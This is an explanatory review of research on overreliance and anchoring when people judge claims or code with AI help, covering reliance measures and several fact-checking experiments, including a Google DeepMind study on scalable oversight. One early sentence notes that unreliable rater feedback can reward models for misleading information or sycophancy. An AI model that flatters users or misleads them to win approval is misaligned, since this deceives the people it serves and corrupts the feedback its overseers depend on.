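# Overreliance and anchoring when people evaluate with AI assistance

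## What overreliance and anchoring are, and how experiments measure them

People who judge claims, answers or computer code increasingly have an AI to help them. Many are raters, whom AI developers pay to judge the quality or correctness of outputs, often those of an AI model. A rater may have to decide whether a sentence about a drug trial is accurate, or whether a few hundred lines of code contain a security flaw. Because the task is hard and time is short, the developer gives the rater help from a second AI. This assistance can be a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score, search results, or a critique (a written account of an output's faults). Overreliance is accepting such assistance when it is wrong, and so doing worse than one would have done without it. Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgement to shift towards a value or suggestion seen first.

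Overreliance and anchoring matter for how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, developers collect raters' judgements and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters approved. If a rater marks a false sentence as accurate, the training rewards the model for writing it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading information or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI assistance should make the feedback more reliable, but it can also change the kind of error that gets through. When raters work alone, a majority vote cancels some of their mistakes because those mistakes partly differ, but it will not correct mistakes that raters share because they all followed the same assistant.

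### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people who work with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controls, and opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use the term misuse for relying on automation where it does not merit reliance, and disuse for rejecting its capabilities. Studies of AI assistance mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance instead, where underreliance means rejecting or ignoring AI assistance when it is right.

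Appropriate reliance is accepting the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See's article uses the phrase in its subtitle but never explicitly defines it, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Lee and See do define trust, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best on offer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendation (r = 0.425, about 18% of the variation). A questionnaire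 about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, such as by marking a true claim false because the AI did. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an AI code review might correctly identify four bugs, and the rater might miss a fifth because they never looked for more.

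To show that the system caused such errors, experiments give people the same cases without it. *Automation*, a NASA report, compared performance on identical events with and without an automated decision aid. Omission errors were associated with the aid, so general complacency could not explain them, but the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also found both benefits and harms in software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When an alert should have appeared and did not, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without alerts.

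### Anchoring without trust

The concept of anchoring comes from psychological research on estimation. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little.

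The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students in both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from that partial product.

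Anchoring differs from misplaced trust because a number can influence people even when they don't trust its source, such as a wheel of fortune. Warning a rater that an AI often errs should reduce the reliance that comes from trust. But if she has already read the AI's score of "8 out of 10", her own score may still end up near 8, even if she distrusts the AI. To prevent that, the interface would have to hide the AI's score until she had formed a view.

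Anchoring and overreliance are harder to tell apart with AI assistance than in the 1974 wheel experiment, because an AI's verdict usually carries information, unlike the random number on the wheel. A rater who moves towards the verdict of a system that is right 80% of the time may be reasoning well. To isolate anchoring, a researcher needs to either use a suggestion that people know is worthless or vary only whether people see the suggestion before or after making their own judgment. Many results that look like anchoring could equally be due to trust in the AI, whether or not that trust is justified.

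### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Overall accuracy, with the AI and without it, cannot show overreliance, since gains on some items cover losses on others. The standard analysis therefore splits the items by whether the AI was right. Let p be the AI's own accuracy, r the person's accuracy on items where the AI is right, and w their accuracy on items where it is wrong. Team accuracy, the share of final judgements that people with AI assistance get right, is then

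T = pr + (1 − p)w

In a hypothetical example, a person judges 100 claims, and the AI is right on 80 of them (p = 0.80). With the AI's help, the person correctly judges 90% of those 80 (r = 0.90) and 30% of the other 20 (w = 0.30). Without help, the same person would have correctly judged 65 claims, split as shown in the table.

| Correct judgements | AI right (80 claims) | AI wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
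|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Person with AI | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Assistance raised the person's overall accuracy from 65% to 78% (last column), but on the claims that the AI got wrong, their correct judgements fell from 9 to 6 (middle column). This drop is the overreliance. The person made 14 errors on those claims with assistance and would have made 11 alone, so the AI added only 3. Claims that fool an AI are often hard for people too, so a low w is weak evidence of overreliance without an unassisted control group judging the same claims.

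The person with the AI also does worse than the AI alone, by two claims. Subtracting p from both sides of the formula gives the reason:

T − p = (1 − p)w − p(1 − r)

The term (1 − p)w is the share of all items on which the person corrects an AI error. The term p(1 − r) is the share on which the person spoils a right answer. T exceeds p only if

(1 − p)w > p(1 − r)

that is, if people fix more AI errors than they spoil right answers. In the example they fix 6 and spoil 8. With r unchanged, w would have to rise above 0.40 for the team to come out ahead. Researchers call it complementarity when human and AI together are more accurate than either alone, and in pooled data it is the exception.

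The condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. Suppose p rises to 0.95 and the person still rejects one right answer in ten. In every 100 answers, they now reject 9.5 right ones, and there are only 5 errors to fix. When r = 0.90, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 91%. Above that, the person's final answers are less accurate than the AI's, even if they correct every AI error.

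Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a related limit for tasks with two possible answers. To beat an AI with accuracy p, a person must accept a share of its recommendations greater than 2p − 1, which is 40% when the AI is 70% accurate and 80% when it is 90% accurate. For example, an AI with 90% accuracy makes 10 errors in 100 cases, so a person who overrides it 25 times can fix at most 10 errors and must spoil at least 15 right answers. Beating the AI is harder with more than two possible answers, because a person can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

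Researchers often choose the value of p in an experiment. Schemmer and colleagues built a classifier that recognised fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, then picked reviews for their participants so that it was right on exactly half. This yields enough AI errors to study, but T in such an experiment does not predict team accuracy in real use. The rates r and w generalise better, though imperfectly, because people rely differently on a system that errs often than on one that seldom does.

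### Readier to accept, or better at telling right from wrong

People's accuracy can rise without their becoming better judges. Suppose a rater checks a model's answers, 70% of which are right. Unassisted, she marks as correct 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. When an AI supplies a fluent explanation for every answer, she marks as correct 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises from 63% to 71%, but the gap between the two rates stays at 30 points. Her accuracy rose because she became more willing to mark answers as correct, and most of them were right. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, her accuracy would have been 65% both with and without the explanations.

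Schoeffer and colleagues work out the extreme case of a person who cannot tell the AI's errors from its right answers and accepts a share A of its recommendations. If the AI's accuracy is p, the person's expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A, which rises linearly with A as long as the AI is better than chance. With an AI of 70% accuracy, such a person scores 50% when accepting half of the recommendations, 58% when accepting 70% of them, and 70% when accepting all of them. Any interface change that makes such people more compliant will therefore look like an improvement. But they can never do better than the AI, and if they accept every recommendation, there is no reason to employ them.

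Lee and See distinguished two qualities of trust, calibration and resolution. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability. A rater who knows that an AI is right 80% of the time, but has no idea which 80%, has calibration without resolution. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and uses a rational decision-maker facing the same task as the benchmark. Part of a person's shortfall against that benchmark comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and part from failing to distinguish one case from another. Telling people to be more sceptical could reduce the loss from following too often, but it wouldn't help them tell the cases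 apart.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how easily one can mistake willingness to follow AI advice for the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw a single merged recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the AI's advice broken down into its parts. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI's advice did not differ measurably between trials where it was right and trials where it was wrong, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as better detection of errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

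### Two measures that need a first answer

The rates r and w have a gap of their own. When a person's final judgement agrees with the AI, the person may have followed it, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice, and for a final answer afterwards. They discard the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the disagreements. The first is relative AI reliance:

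RAIR = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

Its counterpart is relative self-reliance:

RSR = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse.

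Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the classifier's prediction; the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Final accuracy was 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it, a difference that was not significant. The two ratios reveal more than accuracy about how participants used the predictions. RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), and RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

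They also take the high RSR in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but their own results make this doubtful. An RSR of 71.9% means that people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, and a RAIR of 29.6% means that they gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time. People who kept their first answer 70% of the time, whatever the advice, would produce about the same figures. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, so they may have been able to tell the two apart to some extent. The evidence for this is weak because the rise in RAIR is only borderline significant, and the fall in RSR could be real, given standard errors of about 3 points in each group.

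Other explanations have moved the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations by features alone (a 99% confidence interval of 0.3 to 32.9%) and a lower RSR than no explanation (a 95% interval of 1.0 to 24.6%). People accepted more good corrections but also gave up more right answers after wrong advice from the AI. The average effect across both could be positive, negative or zero, depending on how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

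Researchers have not settled on these measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports RAIR and RSR alongside a simpler switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer, regardless of who was right. Terms also vary between the schemes covered in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

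Schoeffer and colleagues note that asking people for a first answer may also make them harder to sway, because they may anchor on their own initial guess. In many real tasks, the rater gives no first answer and sees the claim and the AI's verdict on the same screen. Experiments that copy this arrangement cannot compute RAIR or RSR directly, so they have to use r and w and compare them with the accuracy of other people who judged the same items alone.

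## Fact-checking with a chatbot's verdict and explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, used this single-screen arrangement to compare a chatbot with a search engine as an aid to fact-checking. They recruited 80 crowdworkers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool other crowdworkers. Half of the claims were true, and checking each one required at least two separate Wikipedia sentences. The instructions discouraged participants from looking anything up.

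One of the false claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre guided the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third in Major League history with 2,326 wins as a manager. All of this is correct except the ranking, which should be fifth.

The 80 participants formed five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second had evidence-only assistance, meaning search results without an AI's reasoning or verdict. These results were the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, about 1,900 words per claim. The third group read an explanation by ChatGPT, a short paragraph that included a verdict of true or false. The fourth read a contrastive explanation, in which ChatGPT argued in two side-by-side paragraphs that the claim was true and that it was false. The fifth had both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation shown to the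 third group.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs. Its verdicts were right on 78.0% of the 200 claims in the pool, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs.

### Faster, but worse on the chatbot's errors

Participants who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Passages raised accuracy to 73%, and explanations raised it to 74%. Participants took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 minutes with passages, so the chatbot gave them about the same accuracy in 40% of the time. The comparison changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

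| What participants saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

"Right" and "wrong" refer to the verdict in ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, even in the rows for people who never saw that explanation. The two approximate totals are calculated from the other columns and ChatGPT's 78% accuracy.

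People who read ChatGPT's explanations scored 87% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Overreliance accounts for only part of that 52-point gap. The unaided group also did worse on the claims ChatGPT got wrong (49% against 61%), so those claims were probably harder. Overreliance accounts for the difference between the unaided group's 49% on those claims and the 35% scored by people who read the explanations.

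This 14-point drop is the paper's best-known result, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the gain when ChatGPT was right. Si and colleagues call the drop significant without reporting a test. Each participant saw only about four wrong explanations, so the 35% figure is based on some 70 judgements by 16 people. Participants also varied widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 3. The p-values elsewhere in the paper match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The drop is just significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test, but not on a two-sided test. The gain when ChatGPT was right was 26 points, with a standard error of less than 5.

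### Why ChatGPT alone scored higher

With ChatGPT's accuracy p at 0.78, and the participants' accuracy at r = 0.87 when it was right and w = 0.35 when it was wrong, the two sides of the break-even condition are

(1 − p)w = 0.22 × 0.35 = 0.077

p(1 − r) = 0.78 × 0.13 = 0.101

In every 100 claims, participants corrected about 8 of ChatGPT's errors and wrongly rejected about 10 of its correct answers. The formula gives a team accuracy of 75.6%. Si and colleagues measured 74%, compared with 78% for ChatGPT alone. This 4-point gap is small for a group of 16, and a 95% interval around the team's accuracy just reaches 78%, but there is no sign of complementarity.

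If r stayed the same, w would have to rise to 46% for the people who read explanations to match ChatGPT's accuracy. The unaided group scored 49% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. If the people who read explanations had done as well on those claims, they would have narrowly beaten ChatGPT, with an overall accuracy of about 79%.

The explanations made people more likely to agree with ChatGPT, but they also seem to have helped people distinguish good verdicts from bad ones to some extent. Participants who read them agreed with ChatGPT on 87% of the claims where it was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. The unaided group, who did not see the verdicts, gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 61% and 51% of these claims, a gap of 10 points.

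The Wikipedia passages appear to have helped more. People who read them agreed with ChatGPT on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. The explanation group was just as accurate overall because it agreed more often with ChatGPT, which was usually right. If ChatGPT had been right on only half of the claims, the same rates of agreement would have made people 66.5% accurate with passages and 61% accurate with explanations. The difference between the two gaps could be chance in groups this small, but it suggests that the groups' equal accuracy depended on how often ChatGPT was right.

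### Why people agreed or disagreed

Participants also wrote down how they had reached their judgements. Those who accepted a wrong explanation most often said that it looked convincing, especially if it quoted from the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they seldom suspected the explanations were wrong.

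When people correctly rejected an explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled the claim false, but its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim". Readers can spot such a contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. But a wrong explanation that is consistent gives them no such clue, and this group had no passages to check it against.

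People also rejected explanations that came with the right verdict. In 46.4% of these cases, they relied on a guess or on what they thought they knew. One person who had toured Alcatraz misremembered the prison as having a music room for well-behaved inmates. In another 25.0% of these cases, ChatGPT's verdict was right but its reasoning was wrong or poor.

Participants who took longer over the explanations tended to be less accurate (r = −0.54 across the 16 people in the group). Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored about 78%, so second-guessing may have lowered accuracy on average. The correlation doesn't establish this, because slower readers may have found the task harder.

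### Arguments for both sides

A contrastive explanation argues both for and against a claim, so people have no single verdict to copy. For the Torre claim, ChatGPT's supporting paragraph gave his ranking as third and its refuting paragraph as fifth. Both paragraphs cited "the evidence from Wikipedia", and some participants believed the wrong one.

Contrastive explanations reduced overreliance. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% (p = 0.009) on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008) where it was right. The fall matters more overall because ChatGPT was usually right. In every 100 claims, switching to contrastive explanations would lead people to judge about 5 more correctly where ChatGPT was wrong and about 11 fewer where it was right. At these rates, the switch would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT's accuracy were below 60%, where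 the 21-point gain on its errors would outweigh the 14-point loss on its right answers.

On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were about equally accurate with contrastive explanations (56%) and with the Wikipedia passages (54%). On the rest, they were more accurate with the passages (79% against 73%). So contrastive explanations removed the harm that ordinary explanations did, but people who read only the passages avoided it too.

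Participants' notes help explain the mixed result. In 41.8% of cases they picked the side that seemed stronger. One complained that a supporting argument was "trying too hard" to make the claim true. In 26.9% of cases the two paragraphs reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had not followed the instruction to defend the other side or had conceded the point while doing so. Participants then adopted the shared answer. The agreement was a useful clue, but only because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending some falsehoods. A model that could argue well for either side would give them fewer clues.

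### Passages and explanation together

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both the passages and its explanation judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages, even though both groups could check the claims against the passages. Having the explanation as well didn't save time either. People with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone. They did read the passages, which they mostly relied on when they correctly overruled a wrong explanation (63.5% of cases).

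The data are too imprecise to support Si and colleagues' conclusion that combining the passages with the explanation offers no complementary benefit. Adding passages to the explanation raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors by 8 points (p = 0.15), with a 95% interval from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 22. With groups of 16, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points on these errors. When ChatGPT was right, adding the explanation to the passages raised accuracy from 79% to 87% (p = 0.07). The combination's estimated overall accuracy, 77%, was the highest of the five groups. The results are therefore compatible with a benefit of several points or with none. In the introduction, Si and colleagues instead overstate the benefit, reporting that both remedies significantly reduced overreliance. The reduction was significant only for contrastive explanations. Google DeepMind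 has since tested evidence-only assistance with trained raters.

These figures are also a limited guide to how people would do with newer chatbots, because Si and colleagues generated the explanations in July and August 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) found that GPT-4 already outperformed GPT-3 at fact-checking. If people still rejected 13% of right verdicts, they could not beat a chatbot that was more than about 88% accurate, even if they corrected every error. Their ability to detect errors would probably change too, because many of the successful rejections depended on blatant contradictions, which better models presumably produce less often.

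### Mislabelled headlines and uncertain verdicts

A much larger experiment provides firmer evidence that a chatbot's wrong verdict can mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans the headlines and images of 40 real political news stories. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it on social media. Each half was divided into four groups: a control group saw only the stories, a second group also saw ChatGPT's fact-check of every story, a third could click to see it, and a fourth saw fact-checks by people.

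The main outcome was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Before collecting the data, DeVerna and colleagues publicly registered their prediction that ChatGPT's fact-checks would improve discernment, but the fact-checks did not improve it. Among people who saw every fact-check, belief discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to 0.9. Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was 0.3 points lower. Discernment in sharing also hardly changed.

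ChatGPT was much more accurate on false headlines than on true ones. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. But it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, labeled 4 as false, and gave uncertain answers on 13. Many of the true stories dated from late summer 2022, and the model's knowledge cutoff was in 2021. One true headline reported that Digital World Acquisition Corp had urged its shareholders to delay a merger with Donald Trump's media company. ChatGPT replied that this was highly unlikely and that Trump was not involved in any media company.

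People overrelied on ChatGPT when it called four true headlines false. Its fact-checks reduced belief in those headlines by 12.8 points (95% interval 6.9 to 18.7) compared with people who judged them alone. Unlike the corresponding result in the claims experiment, this one comes from groups of about 240 people, so chance differences between participants are unlikely to explain it. But the analysis was exploratory, and with only four headlines, another mislabelled set could produce a larger or smaller effect.

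When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8 points. This result is weaker because it rests on only two headlines. One was a satirical story about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this. A reader could easily take that reply as mild support for the story, so the rise in belief may come from the particular wording. Other experiments have found that expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy.

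Human fact-checks did much better, raising discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a human author. The human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines, and each opened by plainly stating whether the claim was true or false. ChatGPT was right about 21, and its replies were often long and hedged. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later, at reviewers' request, so they did not randomly assign people between these groups and the earlier ones.

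The results for human fact-checks suggest why ChatGPT's fact-checks failed to help on average. Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people became 15.6 points more likely to believe, while belief in false headlines was largely unchanged. ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines but seldom confirmed the true ones, where a clear confirmation would have helped. Forcing it to choose would not have solved this problem. When DeVerna and colleagues later made GPT-3.5 answer only "true" or "false", it called 13 of the 20 true headlines false.

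Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks opened slightly more than half of them. When they opened one that correctly called a headline false, they were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who had left it closed. The fact-check probably did not cause this, because people chose which ones to open and may have looked up headlines they already believed, then disregarded the answer. If so, the result suggests underreliance, and an optional fact-check would do little for the people who most need it.

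The sample matches the US population in age, sex, race, education and party, but it is selective because the researchers excluded recruits who failed an attention check. In the seven groups with complete records, between 50% and 67% of recruits failed. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna notes that the version of ChatGPT used is now outdated and that participants saw a single response. They could not ask a question or dispute the answer.

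### Four weeks of conversation with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in which participants could argue back. It also tested whether people learn to detect fake news from such conversations or only do better while the chatbot is there. Participants attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged four pairs of a headline and an image, two real and two generated by AI. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new pairs without help. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and Google search, and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

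The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When participants began with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they began with the right one, they kept it in 99%. This gives a value of about 0.81 on Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative AI reliance, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 in their hotel-review experiment. Relative self-reliance, the ability to keep a right answer against wrong advice, cannot be calculated here because Rani and colleagues had removed the 6 of 55 news items that their system misclassified. The 21-point gain therefore reflects the benefit of a chatbot whose errors the researchers had removed. In ordinary use, the same persuasive chatbot would sometimes argue for the wrong answer.

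The more widely reported result is that unassisted accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001). The decline came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by 12.9 points per two-week step. Accuracy on real items barely changed, whereas it should have risen if participants had merely become more inclined to call everything real. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became less vigilant as they came to trust the chatbot to verify the news for them.

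The study cannot establish that the chatbot caused the decline, because it had no control group that judged the same items on the same schedule without AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this. Such a group would have shown whether the items in week 4 were harder, or whether people put in less effort by their third session. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since participants judged the new items at the end of a roughly 40-minute session. They would have been tired in week 0 as well, so fatigue could explain the decline only if it grew from one session to the next.

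The closest available check is the accuracy of the judgements participants made at the start of each session, before any conversation. If the chatbot had done lasting damage to their skills, this should have fallen too. It fell by 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy at the end of sessions fell by 15.3 points, and the difference of 8.5 points could reflect some short-term effect of having just used the chatbot. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 3. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable short-term loss or with none.

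The university's own account of the study, MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, overstates the result. It describes the 15-point fall as a comparison with performance "before the study started", but both figures come from judgements people made just after talking to the chatbot, in the first session and in the last. In judgements made before each conversation, performance fell by a smaller, non-significant 6.8 points.

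The sample was also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 people, who each judged four new items at the end of a session. Their impressions of what they had learned were unreliable. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of them as having begun sceptical and come to feel that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole showed no improvement in unassisted accuracy.

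Some of the chatbot's conversational strategies may teach people more than others. When it asked guiding questions, participants were later somewhat better at spotting fakes alone (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), although they were slightly less accurate during the conversation. When it asked people how confident they were, they later did worse (r = −0.42, p = 0.003). Rani and colleagues did not assign these strategies at random, so the chatbot may have used different ones with people who were already better or worse at the task. Guiding questions were also correlated with higher accuracy before the conversations (r = 0.46), as we would expect if the chatbot asked stronger participants more of them. With about twenty strategies and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations as strong as 0.29 would appear by chance.

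## Google DeepMind's test of nine ways to assist human fact-checkers

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's wrong explanations misled participants who saw them, but not those who read only Wikipedia passages. The groups of 16 were too small for a precise comparison. Jain and colleagues ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. They built an AI fact-checker and showed different combinations of the parts of its output to separate groups of raters. Because an AI alone often performs better than the people it is helping, they also accepted the AI's judgement where it was confident and asked people only about the rest.

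In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk that predates the results, Bridgers (2024) explains why the team chose fact-checking. False statements by chatbots are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to check, and whether a statement is true is arguably a more objective question than which of two answers is better. The raters were weaker fact-checkers than the AI, and the AI was weaker than human experts. The team could therefore use the experts' labels to test whether raters and AI together came closer to those labels than either did alone.

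### How the AI checks a sentence

The test set has 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. Jain and colleagues give a made-up example of the kind of sentence in the set: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." To judge it, a rater has to read the rest of the answer to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

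The AI fact-checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has long since replaced, further trained on fact-checks written by people. It first splits the sentence into separate factual claims. It then searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim and selects the most relevant quotations. Next, it writes an explanation of whether the quotations support each claim. Finally, it rates the whole sentence, counting it as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

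For example, a sentence might call strawberries a good source of vitamin C. The AI splits this into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they contain a significant share of what a person needs. It finds one page that lists an adult's needs as 40 mg a day and another that lists the vitamin C in strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g, and rates the sentence accurate.

To measure the AI's confidence, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded outputs that failed an automatic format check, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict among these was the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it was the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate and 13 inaccurate, the rating would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. There were only two possible verdicts, so the score could not fall below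 0.5.

This score measures how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict, so an AI that made the same mistake in every run would have a confidence of 1. But on this test set the score tracked accuracy fairly well, and the next step depends on that.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

In the first round, 475 people from Prolific judged the sentences without AI assistance, though they could search the web. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and the majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote.)

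Jain and colleagues then tried routing by confidence, accepting the AI's judgement where its confidence was high and sending the remaining cases to people. With a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. The table's figures for the other 1,638 sentences are calculated from the published percentages.

| Majority-vote accuracy | 1,638 confident cases | 280 uncertain cases | All 1,918 |
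|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | about 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Routed by confidence | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

People found the uncertain cases harder too, but their accuracy fell by only about 11 points, while the AI's fell by more than 30. Routing exploits that difference. The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences that people decide, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

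(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This gain amounts to about 30 more sentences right. It is a case of complementarity because the combination beat both the AI and the people. The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012) but imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.7 points, assuming that the errors of people and AI are independent.

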